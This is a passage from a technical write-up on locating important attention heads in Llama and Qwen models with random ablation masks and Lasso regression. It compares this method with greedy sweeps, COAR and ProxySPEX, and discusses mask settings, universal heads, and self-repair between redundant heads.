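Balance is known to help in the closely related problem of group testing, which aims to find a few infected people by testing pooled samples. *Performance of Group Testing Algorithms With Near-Constant Tests-per-Item* (Johnson, Aldridge and Scarlett, 2016) shows that putting each item in nearly the same number of tests reduces the number of tests needed by 23% compared with independent sampling, for two simple decoding methods. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) gives the same intuitive reason, that no item ends up in too few tests. The result does not carry over directly to heads, because a pooled test returns only yes or no and the decoding methods are not Lasso. The benefit may well be greater for heads, since each head appears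 in so few masks that missing one or two matters a great deal.

The number of heads per mask can also vary. With independent sampling at 2%, most masks in Llama 3.1 8B switch off between 12 and 29 heads, and the larger masks do more general damage to the model, which adds noise. *Performance Bounds for Group Testing With Doubly-Regular Designs* (2022) examines designs that fix both the number of tests per item (here, masks per head) and the number of items per test (heads per mask). Bair and colleagues state a balancing rule only for the number of masks per head.

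### The searches compared

Bair and colleagues ran both kinds of masks and both greedy searches on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the points lost on each task after removing the five heads that a search selected, with the number of evaluations in brackets. The last column is the average over three runs with balanced masks, which they report separately.

| Task | Iterative greedy | One-shot greedy | Independent masks | Balanced masks | Balanced masks, average |
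|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) | 40.6 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) | 11.7 |
| Swearing on request | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) | 18.3 |

On GSM8K, balanced masks did as much damage as one-shot search while using a tenth as many evaluations, and 87% as much as iterative greedy search while using a fiftieth as many. They did nearly as much damage as one-shot search on code and far more on swearing. They were weakest on rhyming, where they did only 58% as much damage as iterative search. Collateral damage was similar for all the methods. The average score on general benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 2.8 points with balanced masks and by 0.3 to 2.7 points with iterative search.

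In all four tasks, the run in the comparison did more damage than the average run, and for rhyming it did nearly twice as much. Removing the heads found by a typical search with 100 balanced masks lowers the model's GSM8K score by about 41 points, 7 fewer than with the one-shot sweep. That is still a good result for a tenth of the compute, but the faster method is somewhat less accurate.

The evaluation counts also leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues try several combinations of mask count and ablation fraction for each model and task, and keep the one that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage on the sample. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at three ablation fractions each. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than a one-shot sweep of the same model. The method does save evaluations if the good settings are already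 known or the model has many more heads.

Independent masks did worse than balanced ones on three tasks and equally well on swearing, where they needed twice as many evaluations. The three gaps were 6 to 9 points, each between one and two times the standard deviation between runs on the same task, so these results alone would be weak evidence. But independent masks can also leave heads untested, so balanced masks are the better default.

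The lists of heads help explain the scores. For each task, all four searches found the same one or two dominant heads, but the other heads they found mostly differed. For GSM8K, the shared heads were L16H21 and L15H13, which together account for a loss of about 35 points. The shared head was L24H31 for code, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming. Bair and colleagues also measured the overlap with the one-shot ranking for GSM8K. On average, searches with 100 masks recovered half of that ranking's top two heads and a third of its top five.

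Low overlap further down the list may not matter much, because the reference ranking is itself noisy there. But it does mean that a list of five heads from one search probably contains one or two important heads and some that happened to share masks with them, rather than the five most important heads.

In the swearing task, removing L11H2 alone lowers the score by 81.8 points. One-shot greedy search also found this head, but removing its full set of five lowered the score by only 59.9 points, so removing the other four seems to have offset part of the drop. The difference could also be due to chance, because the test has just 12 prompts and the score is the number of swear words in the answers. Either way, the large lead of balanced masks over one-shot search on this task is weak evidence of which method is better at finding heads.

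### Estimating interactions as well

An additive model cannot represent two parts that matter only in combination. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *SPEX* with words instead of heads. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores each word separately assigns positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", because it cannot represent the double negative. SPEX masks parts of the input and also estimates the effects of combinations, which takes tens of thousands of masks for an input with about 1,000 parts.

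ProxySPEX, a successor that needs less compute, also works on attention heads, and Bair and colleagues compared it with their own method on GSM8K. With 500 evaluations, ProxySPEX found five heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.9 points. Their method, which uses balanced masks and assumes additive effects, found heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.1 points with 300 evaluations and 34.1 points with 100.

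ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it used only 500 evaluations, while its developers used 5,000 in similar experiments. But it also had fewer heads to search. It searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, which include both dominant math heads, while the additive method searched all 1,024. The comparison suggests that estimating interactions is unnecessary for finding one or two heads with large separate effects, but it cannot show whether other important heads went unnoticed because they matter only in combination.

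### Regression without the sparsity assumption

Two years earlier, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) used random masks and a linear model without assuming that few components matter. Its method, COAR, works on one example at a time, such as an image. It repeatedly removes a random, fixed-size subset of the components and records the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. It then fits one coefficient per component by ordinary least squares, with no penalty.

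To test the coefficients, Shah and colleagues draw new random subsets of components, predict each margin by adding up the coefficients of the components that remain, and compare the predictions with the margins they measure after removing those subsets. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured margins for new subsets of the same size as those used in the fit. The components are filters in the two image models and small groups of weights in the two language models, so they are much smaller than heads.

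| Model and task | Components | Masks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 0.66 |

For the ResNet-50, adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34. Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. COAR is fitted to models that lack 5% of their components and tested on other models that lack 5%, while each single ablation removes only one component. The result therefore shows that single ablations are a poor guide to the effect of removing many components at once, but not that they are wrong about single components.

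COAR still predicted better than single ablation on the ResNet-50 when it used a fifth of the masks. That is 20,000 masks, slightly fewer than the 22,720 runs needed to test every filter, so the difference in compute does not explain COAR's advantage.

These correlations are also some of the best evidence that effects roughly add. A correlation of 0.65 means that a simple sum accounts for about 42% of the variation in the margin, and one of 0.85 for about 72%. The rest comes from interactions and errors in the estimated coefficients. Bair and colleagues judge their searches differently, by how much damage removing the top five heads does. A search can pass that test by getting two heads right, even if its other thousand coefficients are useless for prediction.

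For the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary least squares would need at least 1,025 masks, one for each head and one for the intercept. That is more than a one-shot sweep needs, and Shah and colleagues used even more per component, about 2 to 22 masks. The sparsity assumption reduces the number to 100, or about one mask for every ten heads.

The assumption leaves out small effects. Lasso sets most of them to zero, and it could not estimate them from so few masks anyway. An ability that depends slightly on each of 300 heads will therefore look much like one that depends on none, and the search will return five heads in both cases because step 4 always returns five.

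Bair and colleagues saw a similar result with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Removing the five heads that their search selected for the biology questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.5% to 72.0%. The greedy searches did not produce a large drop either, so probably the assumption that a few heads carry this knowledge is wrong and more masks would not have helped.

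## Choosing the number of masks and how many heads each removes

A random-mask search has two main settings, the number of masks $n$ and the ablation fraction $p$. Their product $np$ is the coverage, the number of masks in which a given head is off. Raising $p$ increases coverage without adding evaluations, but it also damages the model more. Once the model gets nearly every question wrong, ablating another important head barely changes its score. Raising $n$ increases coverage without this extra damage, but each added mask requires another evaluation.

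### Coverage and damage

The table shows calculated figures for 100 masks on the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B as the ablation fraction rises. A head's "twin" is another head that is off in exactly the same masks. The last column multiplies the number of heads each mask removes by 1.2 points, the average GSM8K loss per head when Bair and colleagues removed random heads.

| Ablation fraction | Heads off per mask | Coverage | Heads with a twin | Estimated loss per mask on GSM8K |
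|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | all | 12 points |
| 0.02 | 20 | 2 | 19% | 24 points |
| 0.05 | 51 | 5 | almost none | 61 points |
| 0.10 | 102 | 10 | almost none | 122 points |

With 100 masks that each remove a fraction 0.01 of the heads, each head is off in one mask, together with about nine others. These heads are always on or off together, so regression cannot separate their effects. Bair and colleagues call this setting a reasonable lower bound because it measures every head once, but it can only narrow the search to a group of about ten heads.

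With 100 masks at 0.02, only about one head in five still has a twin. Using 200 masks at 0.01 gives the same coverage and lowers that share to 5%, because twice as many masks form four times as many pairs. Each mask also removes only ten heads, but the search takes twice as many evaluations.

The estimated losses come from a control experiment, in which Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B:

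| Test | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | −6.0 | 5.8 |
| Arithmetic | +0.9 | 3.9 |
| MBPP (writing code) | −1.2 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −2.7 | 1.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | −2.8 | 3.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | −0.2 | 0.4 |

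GSM8K is the most fragile of these tests, perhaps because the model has to write out several steps and one mistake can make the answer wrong. The right ablation fraction therefore depends on the task. If the losses simply added up, a mask with 51 heads would lower the score by 61 points on GSM8K but only about 12 on MBPP. They can't add up exactly, since a mask twice that size would then lower the GSM8K score by 122 points, and the intact model scores only 78.5%. But the estimate suggests that at a fraction of 0.05, Llama 3.1 8B has too few correct answers left on GSM8K for removing its top math head to have its full 28-point effect.

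### Why a higher fraction does not reduce the noise

It might seem that a coverage of ten would at least give a steadier estimate than a coverage of two, as long as the model still works. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. The five random heads caused losses with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so each head contributes a variance of about $5.8^2/5 \approx 6.8$. In a model with $N$ heads, a mask removes $pN$ of them, and their combined effects vary from mask to mask with a variance of $6.8\,pN$. The estimated effect of one head is roughly an average over the $np$ masks in which it is off, so its variance is

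$$\frac{6.8\,pN}{np} = 6.8\,\frac{N}{n}$$

The fraction of heads ablated in each mask doesn't affect how much noise the other ablated heads add to a head's estimate. Ablating five times as many heads per mask measures each head five times as often, but it also puts five times as many other heads into each mask, and these effects cancel. Only using more masks reduces this noise. For 1,024 heads, its standard deviation is 8.3 points with 100 masks, 5.9 with 200 and 4.8 with 300.

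With 100 masks, the top math head barely stands out. Its effect of 28 points is more than three times the noise, but the search compares 1,024 heads, and the largest of 1,024 chance effects would be about 27 points. With 300 masks, the largest chance effect falls to about 16 points, and the head is clearly visible. The calculation assumes that effects add and that chance effects follow a normal distribution, so the figures are only rough. They still support a simple rule, which is to make the fraction of heads each mask removes just high enough for most heads to have their own set of masks, and to use any further compute for more masks. Pairs of heads that matter only together are an exception, because a mask has to remove both to show their effect.

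Each score also comes from only 100 questions. At an accuracy of 78.5%, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.785 \times 0.215 / 100}$, or 4.1 points. Every mask uses the same questions, so an unusually easy sample raises all the scores and the intercept absorbs the difference. But a head's effect on these 100 questions can differ from its effect on the full test by several points, and using more masks does not reduce that error.

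Doubling the number of questions takes as much compute as doubling the number of masks. With 100 masks, the noise from other heads is about twice the standard error, so adding masks is probably a better use of compute than adding questions. Bair and colleagues report that the ranking of heads was stable with 100 questions, though they did not test other sample sizes extensively.

### Universal heads

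A few heads can each ruin a mask. Searches for different tasks kept returning the same three heads in Llama 3.1 8B, so Bair and colleagues labelled them universal and studied them separately. The table shows the model's scores and the effect of removing each head alone.

| Test | Intact score | L0H31 off | L1H29 off | L1H31 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | −9.1 | −77.3 | −77.2 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3 | −2.6 | −85.3 | −85.3 |
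| MBPP | 58.4 | −25.6 | −58.4 | −13.6 |
| HumanEval | 68.3 | −68.3 | −68.3 | −68.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | −32.4 | −49.3 | −47.8 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | −4.4 | −44.8 | −0.2 |
| Swearing on request | 100.0 | −12.5 | −0.3 | −16.7 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Calling the three heads "universal" slightly exaggerates. Removing L1H31 lowers the GSM8K score to about 1% but hardly affects MMLU, and none of the three matters for rhyming.

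Without L1H29, the model makes more mistakes and also fails in unusual ways. On GSM8K it often repeats one sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP it answers every question with the same function, which tests for prime numbers. On HumanEval it prints a string of backticks, and on multiple-choice tests it gives every option a very low probability. Bair and colleagues take this as a sign that universal heads support basic functions needed for coherent text.

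Those functions are less clear. L0H31 puts nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Language models often have heads that attend mostly to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink, and L0H31 may help create it. Bair and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, based on a small set of experiments.

The two smaller Llama models have universal heads in similar places, among the last heads of the first two layers. These are L0H22, L0H23 and L1H23 in Llama 3.2 3B, and L0H29, L0H31, L1H29 and L1H31 in Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B each have one universal head, L0H3 and L0H27 respectively, in the first layer but not at its end. Bair and colleagues list none for Qwen 2.5 3B.

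In a search for math heads, a mask that removes L1H29 or L1H31 gives almost no information about the other heads it removes. Removing either one already brings the score near 1%, so the score looks the same whether or not the mask also removes the top math head. If each mask removes a fraction $p$ of the heads, the chance that it removes at least one of these two is $1 - (1-p)^2$, which is 2% at $p = 0.01$, 4% at 0.02, 10% at 0.05 and 19% at 0.1.

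At 0.02, about four of the 100 masks are therefore wasted. Each wasted mask also removes about 20 other heads, and each of those heads is removed by only one other mask. The top math head has about an 8% chance of being one of these heads. If it is, the search has only one useful measurement of it, from a mask that also removes about 20 other heads.

At a fraction of 0.1, the search wastes 19 masks but still leaves about eight useful masks for each head, so universal heads alone would not rule out a high fraction. The combined damage from removing ordinary heads is the stronger reason to keep the fraction low.

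Once a model's universal heads are known, leaving them on in every mask might be simpler than discarding them from the results, and would keep them from spoiling any measurement.

### Tuning the settings

Bair and colleagues tune both settings in four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the task. They used 100 problems for GSM8K and for MBPP, 6 of their 12 swearing prompts and 50 of their 113 rhyming prompts.
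2. Run the search with 100, 200 and 300 masks, each at fractions of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. In their own experiments they went up to 400 masks and tried fractions up to 0.1.
3. For each combination, remove the top five heads together and measure the score on the same sample.
4. Keep the combination whose heads do the most damage, and measure their effect on the full test and on general benchmarks.

They ended up with these settings, given as the number of masks followed by the ablation fraction:

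| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100, 0.02 | 200, 0.01 | 200, 0.01 | 100, 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 200, 0.01 | 200, 0.01 | 100, 0.02 | 200, 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 200, 0.01 | 200, 0.01 | 200, 0.02 | 100, 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100, 0.05 | 100, 0.05 | 200, 0.05 | 200, 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100, 0.02 | 100, 0.02 | 200, 0.01 | 100, 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 200, 0.02 | 200, 0.05 | 200, 0.05 | 100, 0.02 |

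Of the 24 settings, 14 have a coverage of two, and the other ten have a coverage of four, five or ten. This fits the calculation above, in which two masks per head are enough to separate most heads and further coverage adds little.

Qwen 2.5 14B has the highest fractions of heads removed per mask. At 0.05, each mask removes 96 of its 1,920 heads. Universal heads may be part of the reason, as removing the one in this model lowers its math score by only about 20 points. For Qwen 2.5 3B, which has no known universal heads, the fraction is also 0.05 on two tasks. Across the three Llama models, 0.05 is used only once, for rhyming, which removing their universal heads hardly affects. But removing the universal head of Qwen 2.5 14B lowers its code score by over 44 points, and the chosen fraction for code is still 0.05, so universal heads can't be the whole explanation.

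The choice between settings is also noisy. When searches of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K were repeated with the same settings, the loss from removing the heads they found varied with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If all nine combinations were equally good, the best of nine runs would beat the average by about 10 points through luck. The best-scoring settings in the table may therefore be no better than their neighbours.

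This matters less for someone who only wants a damaging set of heads. Step 3 tests each set directly, so even a set found by luck does damage the model, at least on the sample. The tuning amounts to running nine searches and keeping the best. But a new search with the same settings will usually find a less damaging set, because the best result was partly due to luck. This may be why the balanced-mask runs that Bair and colleagues compared with greedy search did more damage than the average run.

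Step 3 also favors combinations that find heads whose removal does any kind of damage. A combination that returned L1H29 would beat all the others, so universal heads have to be removed from the lists before the comparison.

Reusing masks would cut the full grid of nine combinations from 1,800 evaluations to 900, which is still nearly as many as a one-shot sweep of Llama 3.1 8B. An experimenter can run 300 masks at each fraction and fit the smaller searches to the first 100 and 200 of them, as long as each block of 100 is balanced. A grid that also includes 400 masks and a fraction of 0.1 takes 4,000 evaluations without reuse and 1,600 with it.

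The published code, locuslab's *llm-components*, makes it easy to skip the tuning. Its example command runs 100 masks at a fraction of 0.02 on 100 GSM8K problems and includes an option for balanced masks. Without that option, the program draws each head independently, which did worse in most of the comparisons.

### The gain from more masks

Bair and colleagues repeated the GSM8K search on Llama 3.1 8B with more masks. The losses after removing the top five heads, shown below, are means and standard deviations over three runs. The last two columns show how many of the one-shot sweep's top two and top five heads the searches recovered.

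| Masks | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on arithmetic | Loss on general benchmarks | Top two recovered | Top five recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| 200 | 44.1 ± 10.3 | 66.3 ± 10.1 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 67% | 40% |
| 300 | 52.4 ± 3.9 | 71.8 ± 5.2 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 67% | 53% |

The difference between 100 and 200 masks is well within the variation between runs. Increasing the number from 100 to 300 makes the drop on GSM8K nearly 12 points larger, which is harder to explain by chance, although each setting had only three runs. In the comparison with ProxySPEX, however, removing the heads found with 300 masks lowered the score by only 41.1 points. That drop is almost three standard deviations smaller than the average in the table, so the true standard deviation between runs is probably larger than 3.9 points.

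With 300 masks, the average loss is higher than the 47.9 points from the one-shot sweep and close to the 55.4 from iterative greedy search. The rule in step 4 selects 300 masks for GSM8K, but Bair and colleagues chose 100 because they prioritized efficiency and 100 masks already did substantial damage. For anyone without tuned settings, 300 masks at a single moderate fraction look like a better choice than the full grid, since they take a sixth of the evaluations.

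The recovery figures come from only three runs. With two top heads to find in each run, the searches had six chances to recover one and succeeded in three, four and four of them. So even with 300 masks, a search can miss one of the two dominant math heads. If the loss columns report the same runs, the sets missing a top head must have included other heads whose removal did similar damage, because the average loss was still higher than that of the one-shot set.

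### When Lasso notices a head

The ablation fraction also decides how large an effect must be before Lasso gives a head a non-zero coefficient. Suppose that all coefficients start at zero, so the model predicts the average score $\bar{y}$ for every mask. Moving head $j$'s coefficient slightly away from zero adds $\lambda$ to the penalty per unit. It reduces the error term, per unit, by the size of the covariance between the head's column in the mask matrix and the scores:

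$$\left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi_{ij}\,(y_i - \bar{y}) \right|$$

The move pays off only if this covariance is larger than $\lambda$. For a head that is off in a share $p$ of the masks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average score with the head off, $\bar{y}_{\text{off}}$, and the average score with it on, $\bar{y}_{\text{on}}$. The condition is therefore

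$$p(1-p)\,\left| \bar{y}_{\text{off}} - \bar{y}_{\text{on}} \right| > \lambda$$

If no head meets it, every coefficient stays at zero. Once some heads have entered, the same kind of test applies to what they leave unexplained. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value that Bair and colleagues use, the smallest difference that counts depends on the units of the score:

| Ablation fraction | Scores from 0 to 100 | Scores from 0 to 1 |
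|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 point | 101 points |
| 0.02 | 0.51 points | 51 points |
| 0.05 | 0.21 points | 21 points |
| 0.10 | 0.11 points | 11 points |

The paper does not state the units of the scores used in the regression. It defines accuracy as a fraction of correct responses but reports its results in percent, and the instructions for locuslab's code do not mention units. Given the chosen settings, the scores were almost certainly in percent or on a similarly large scale. For code in Llama 3.1 8B, the masking fraction was 0.01. With scores from 0 to 1, a head would then have needed an impossible effect of 101 points, and the search would have returned only zeros. Instead, it found L24H31, the same top head as the greedy searches.

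A second group's settings are consistent with this. *See What I See, Know What I Think* uses a penalty of 0.0001 and reports accuracies as fractions. Multiplying all the scores by 100 selects the same heads as dividing the penalty by 100, so 0.0001 with fractions is equivalent to 0.01 with percentages. It is worth checking the scale of the scores before copying the 0.01.

When effects are measured in percentage points, the penalty is very weak. At a fraction of 0.02, it selects any head with an apparent effect above half a point, while chance effects at 100 masks have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so it does little to exclude irrelevant heads. Blocking chance effects of up to 27 points would require a penalty of about $0.0196 \times 27 \approx 0.53$, some 50 times higher. With that penalty, the 28-point math head would only just be selected, and in an unlucky run no head would be.

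With 300 masks, a penalty of about 0.31 should be enough to filter out chance effects while leaving the top math head with a coefficient of about 12 points. With 100 masks, the search has to include many irrelevant heads and rely on the ranking to separate them from the important ones.

### Settings in other studies

Other researchers have made quite different choices. The table compares them with two of the settings above. The number of heads or components turned off per mask and the coverage are calculated.

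| Study and model | Heads or components | Masks | Ablation fraction | Off per mask | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1,024 | 100 | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| Bair and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B, GSM8K | 1,920 | 100 | 5% | 96 | 5 |
| *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 200 | 5% | 58 | 10 |
| Shah and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 1,136 | 5,000 |
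| Shah and colleagues, GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 1,613 | 5,000 |

Shah and colleagues, who fit their regression without a penalty, have by far the highest coverage. They need high coverage because they estimate every component's effect, not just the few largest, but they could have used fewer masks. In a small image model, using a fifth of the masks lowered the correlation between predicted and measured outputs only from 0.70 to 0.65. Even with a tenth of the masks, the predictions were better than those from removing components one at a time.

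To choose the ablation fraction, they removed random sets of components at each candidate fraction and measured how far accuracy fell and how well the damaged model's outputs still correlated with those of the intact model. This didn't require running the regression. Removing 15% of the components clearly lowered the accuracy of their two ResNets but not that of a vision transformer, and removing 1% did little harm. They chose 10% for the smaller ResNet, 5% for the larger one and the vision transformer, and 2.5% for the language models.

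The same check would work for a search for heads. Testing a few dozen random masks at each fraction would show where the score collapses and take far fewer evaluations than a grid of complete searches. The check would not show whether the coverage is high enough, but that can be calculated.

Shah and colleagues also fitted the ResNet-50 at ablation fractions of 5% and 10%, and tested each fit across a range of other fractions. The 5% fit predicted light ablations better and the 10% fit predicted heavy ones better, so a fit works best near the fraction that produced it. This also favors low fractions in a search for heads, because the final test removes five of 1,024 heads, or about 0.5%, which is much closer to masks that remove 1% or 2% than to masks that remove 10%.

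*See What I See, Know What I Think*, a study of communication between models, used the ranking differently. One copy of Qwen3-4B reads a question and passes its stored keys and values to a second copy, which writes the answer. Four heads share each set of keys and values, so the study summed the four Lasso coefficients in each group and ranked the 288 groups by the total. It then kept the stored values of the top groups and set the rest to zero.

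When the second copy could also read the question, keeping the top 50 groups gave 87.6% on GSM8K, compared with 60.5% for 50 random groups, so 200 masks were enough for a useful ranking. With only 10 groups, the top groups (88.3%) and random ones (88.4%) scored about the same, probably because the second copy could answer from the question alone. According to the study, 200 measurements are few for 1,152 coefficients. Many lower-ranked coefficients are at or near zero, so the order of those groups depends partly on how the program breaks ties.

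*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) comes closest to testing the trade-off directly. It looks for heads behind simple skills such as arithmetic and telling odd numbers from even ones. Quirke first ran 256 balanced masks that each removed 32 heads and then, to reduce the general damage, 1,024 masks that each removed 8. In Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, both designs switch each head off eight times, but the second spreads the removals over four times as many masks. By the calculation above, this should halve the noise from other heads.

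Quirke used orthogonal matching pursuit instead of Lasso. It picks the head that best explains the scores, refits, picks the head that best explains what is left, and repeats until it has a fixed number of heads, here 20. It needs no penalty, so the units of the score do not matter, but someone has to choose the number of heads.

The random masks recovered the top head for arithmetic in Qwen 2.5 7B and the top head for questions about digits in Llama 3 8B, but not all of the five-head sets that Quirke had found by removing heads one at a time. The arithmetic head was easy to find because removing it alone lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.258, about five times as much as removing any other head in its set. Quirke reports the two designs together, so it is unclear whether the lighter masks recovered anything that the heavier ones missed.

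The lighter design also lost the main advantage of random masks, needing fewer evaluations than a one-shot sweep. It uses 1,024 evaluations, while a sweep needs 1,024 for Llama 3 8B and 784 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In several of the Llama and Mistral cases, Quirke found many heads with small effects and no sharp divide between important heads and the rest, so a regression designed to detect a few large effects had less to detect.

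## When the effects of heads do not add up

A sweep ranks heads by what the model loses without each one, and a regression on random masks assumes that these losses roughly add. Both can miss heads that depend on each other. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the points lost when only head A or only head B is off, and $L_{AB}$ the points lost when both are off. The interaction between the two heads is

$$I_{AB} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

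Two heads are redundant if their interaction is positive, meaning that removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. If the interaction is negative, removing both lowers performance by less than that sum. The table gives an invented example of each, with an additive pair for comparison.

| Pair | Only A off | Only B off | Both off | Interaction |
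|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 15 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Redundant | 5 | 5 | 40 | +30 |
| Chain | 30 | 30 | 30 | −30 |

When two heads redundantly do the same job, performance holds up until both are removed. When head A passes information to head B in a chain, removing either one does as much damage as removing both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these arrangements as logic gates. A component with an OR gate needs only one of its inputs, a component with an AND gate needs all of them, and a component with an ADDER gate sums them. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

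A negative interaction can also arise because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Ablating either of the universal heads L1H29 and L1H31 removes nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score, so their interaction must be −76 points or lower, regardless of what the two heads compute.

Redundancy is the bigger problem for a search. Ablating a redundant head on its own causes a drop of only 5 points, so the redundant heads could easily fall out of the ranking, while both heads in the chain still look important.

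### Self-repair

The best-studied redundancy in language models is self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for a removed one. Researchers described it in GPT-2 small in 2022, using the sentences about a giver and a recipient. Three heads, called "name movers", copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the model's preference for the right name in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. In the intact model this preference was 2.57, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing those eight as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

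*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the total drop in the predicted token's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that logit. For most layers the total drop was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle depths, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

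An earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead the network to develop backup components. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, with very little on some, while on others the prediction improved without the head.

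Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair that don't require a spare head. In one, the model rescales the stream before computing its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect on the logits. This explained up to about 30% of the self-repair. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the stream on every token examined, while resampling shrank it on 91% of them, so zero ablation can also distort a head's effect in this way.

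In the other mechanism, MLP neurons partly cancel what a head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposing effect that was already present before ablation. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. They turned the signal in these neurons down in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly along a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on would have stayed idle until the signal fell below some level. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal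 in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small also fitted the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

The evidence is good for these cases, but it covers only one true-or-false task and the sentences about two people. The difference between a backup and a counterweight would matter to a search, because an idle backup has zero importance, while removing a counterweight from the intact model should improve the score, so a sweep would give it negative importance. In both cases the later component's effect depends on the earlier one, so their effects do not add.

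Some abilities seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models rely on to represent whether something is alive, then repeated the search on the rest of each model and found no compact replacement. How heads share a task can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in Pythia-14M that attend to the words that settle an ambiguous word's meaning. After 2,000 training steps, removing both did much more damage than removing either one. This fits redundancy, although removing two heads with separate effects would also do more damage than removing one. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

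Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually stands out even if the model makes up for much of its loss. Such a head is hard to detect when the repair is complete or nearly complete.

### A pair that both searches miss

Suppose that two heads of Llama 3.1 8B, G and H, can each fully compensate for the loss of the other. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. One-shot greedy search and gradient estimates therefore miss both heads. Iterative greedy search would find H if G had already been removed, but its first sweep would give no reason to remove G.

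At an ablation fraction of 0.02, a random mask removes both heads with probability $0.02^2$, or 1 in 2,500. A search with 100 masks therefore has only a 4% chance of including one that removes both. The separate coefficients of G and H don't help identify the pair either. Only 2% of the masks that remove G also remove H, so removing G lowers the score by an average of $0.02 \times 40 = 0.8$ points, about a tenth of the noise from other heads.

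| Ablation fraction | Heads off per mask | Masks that remove both G and H | Average effect of G | Masks needed to remove both five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
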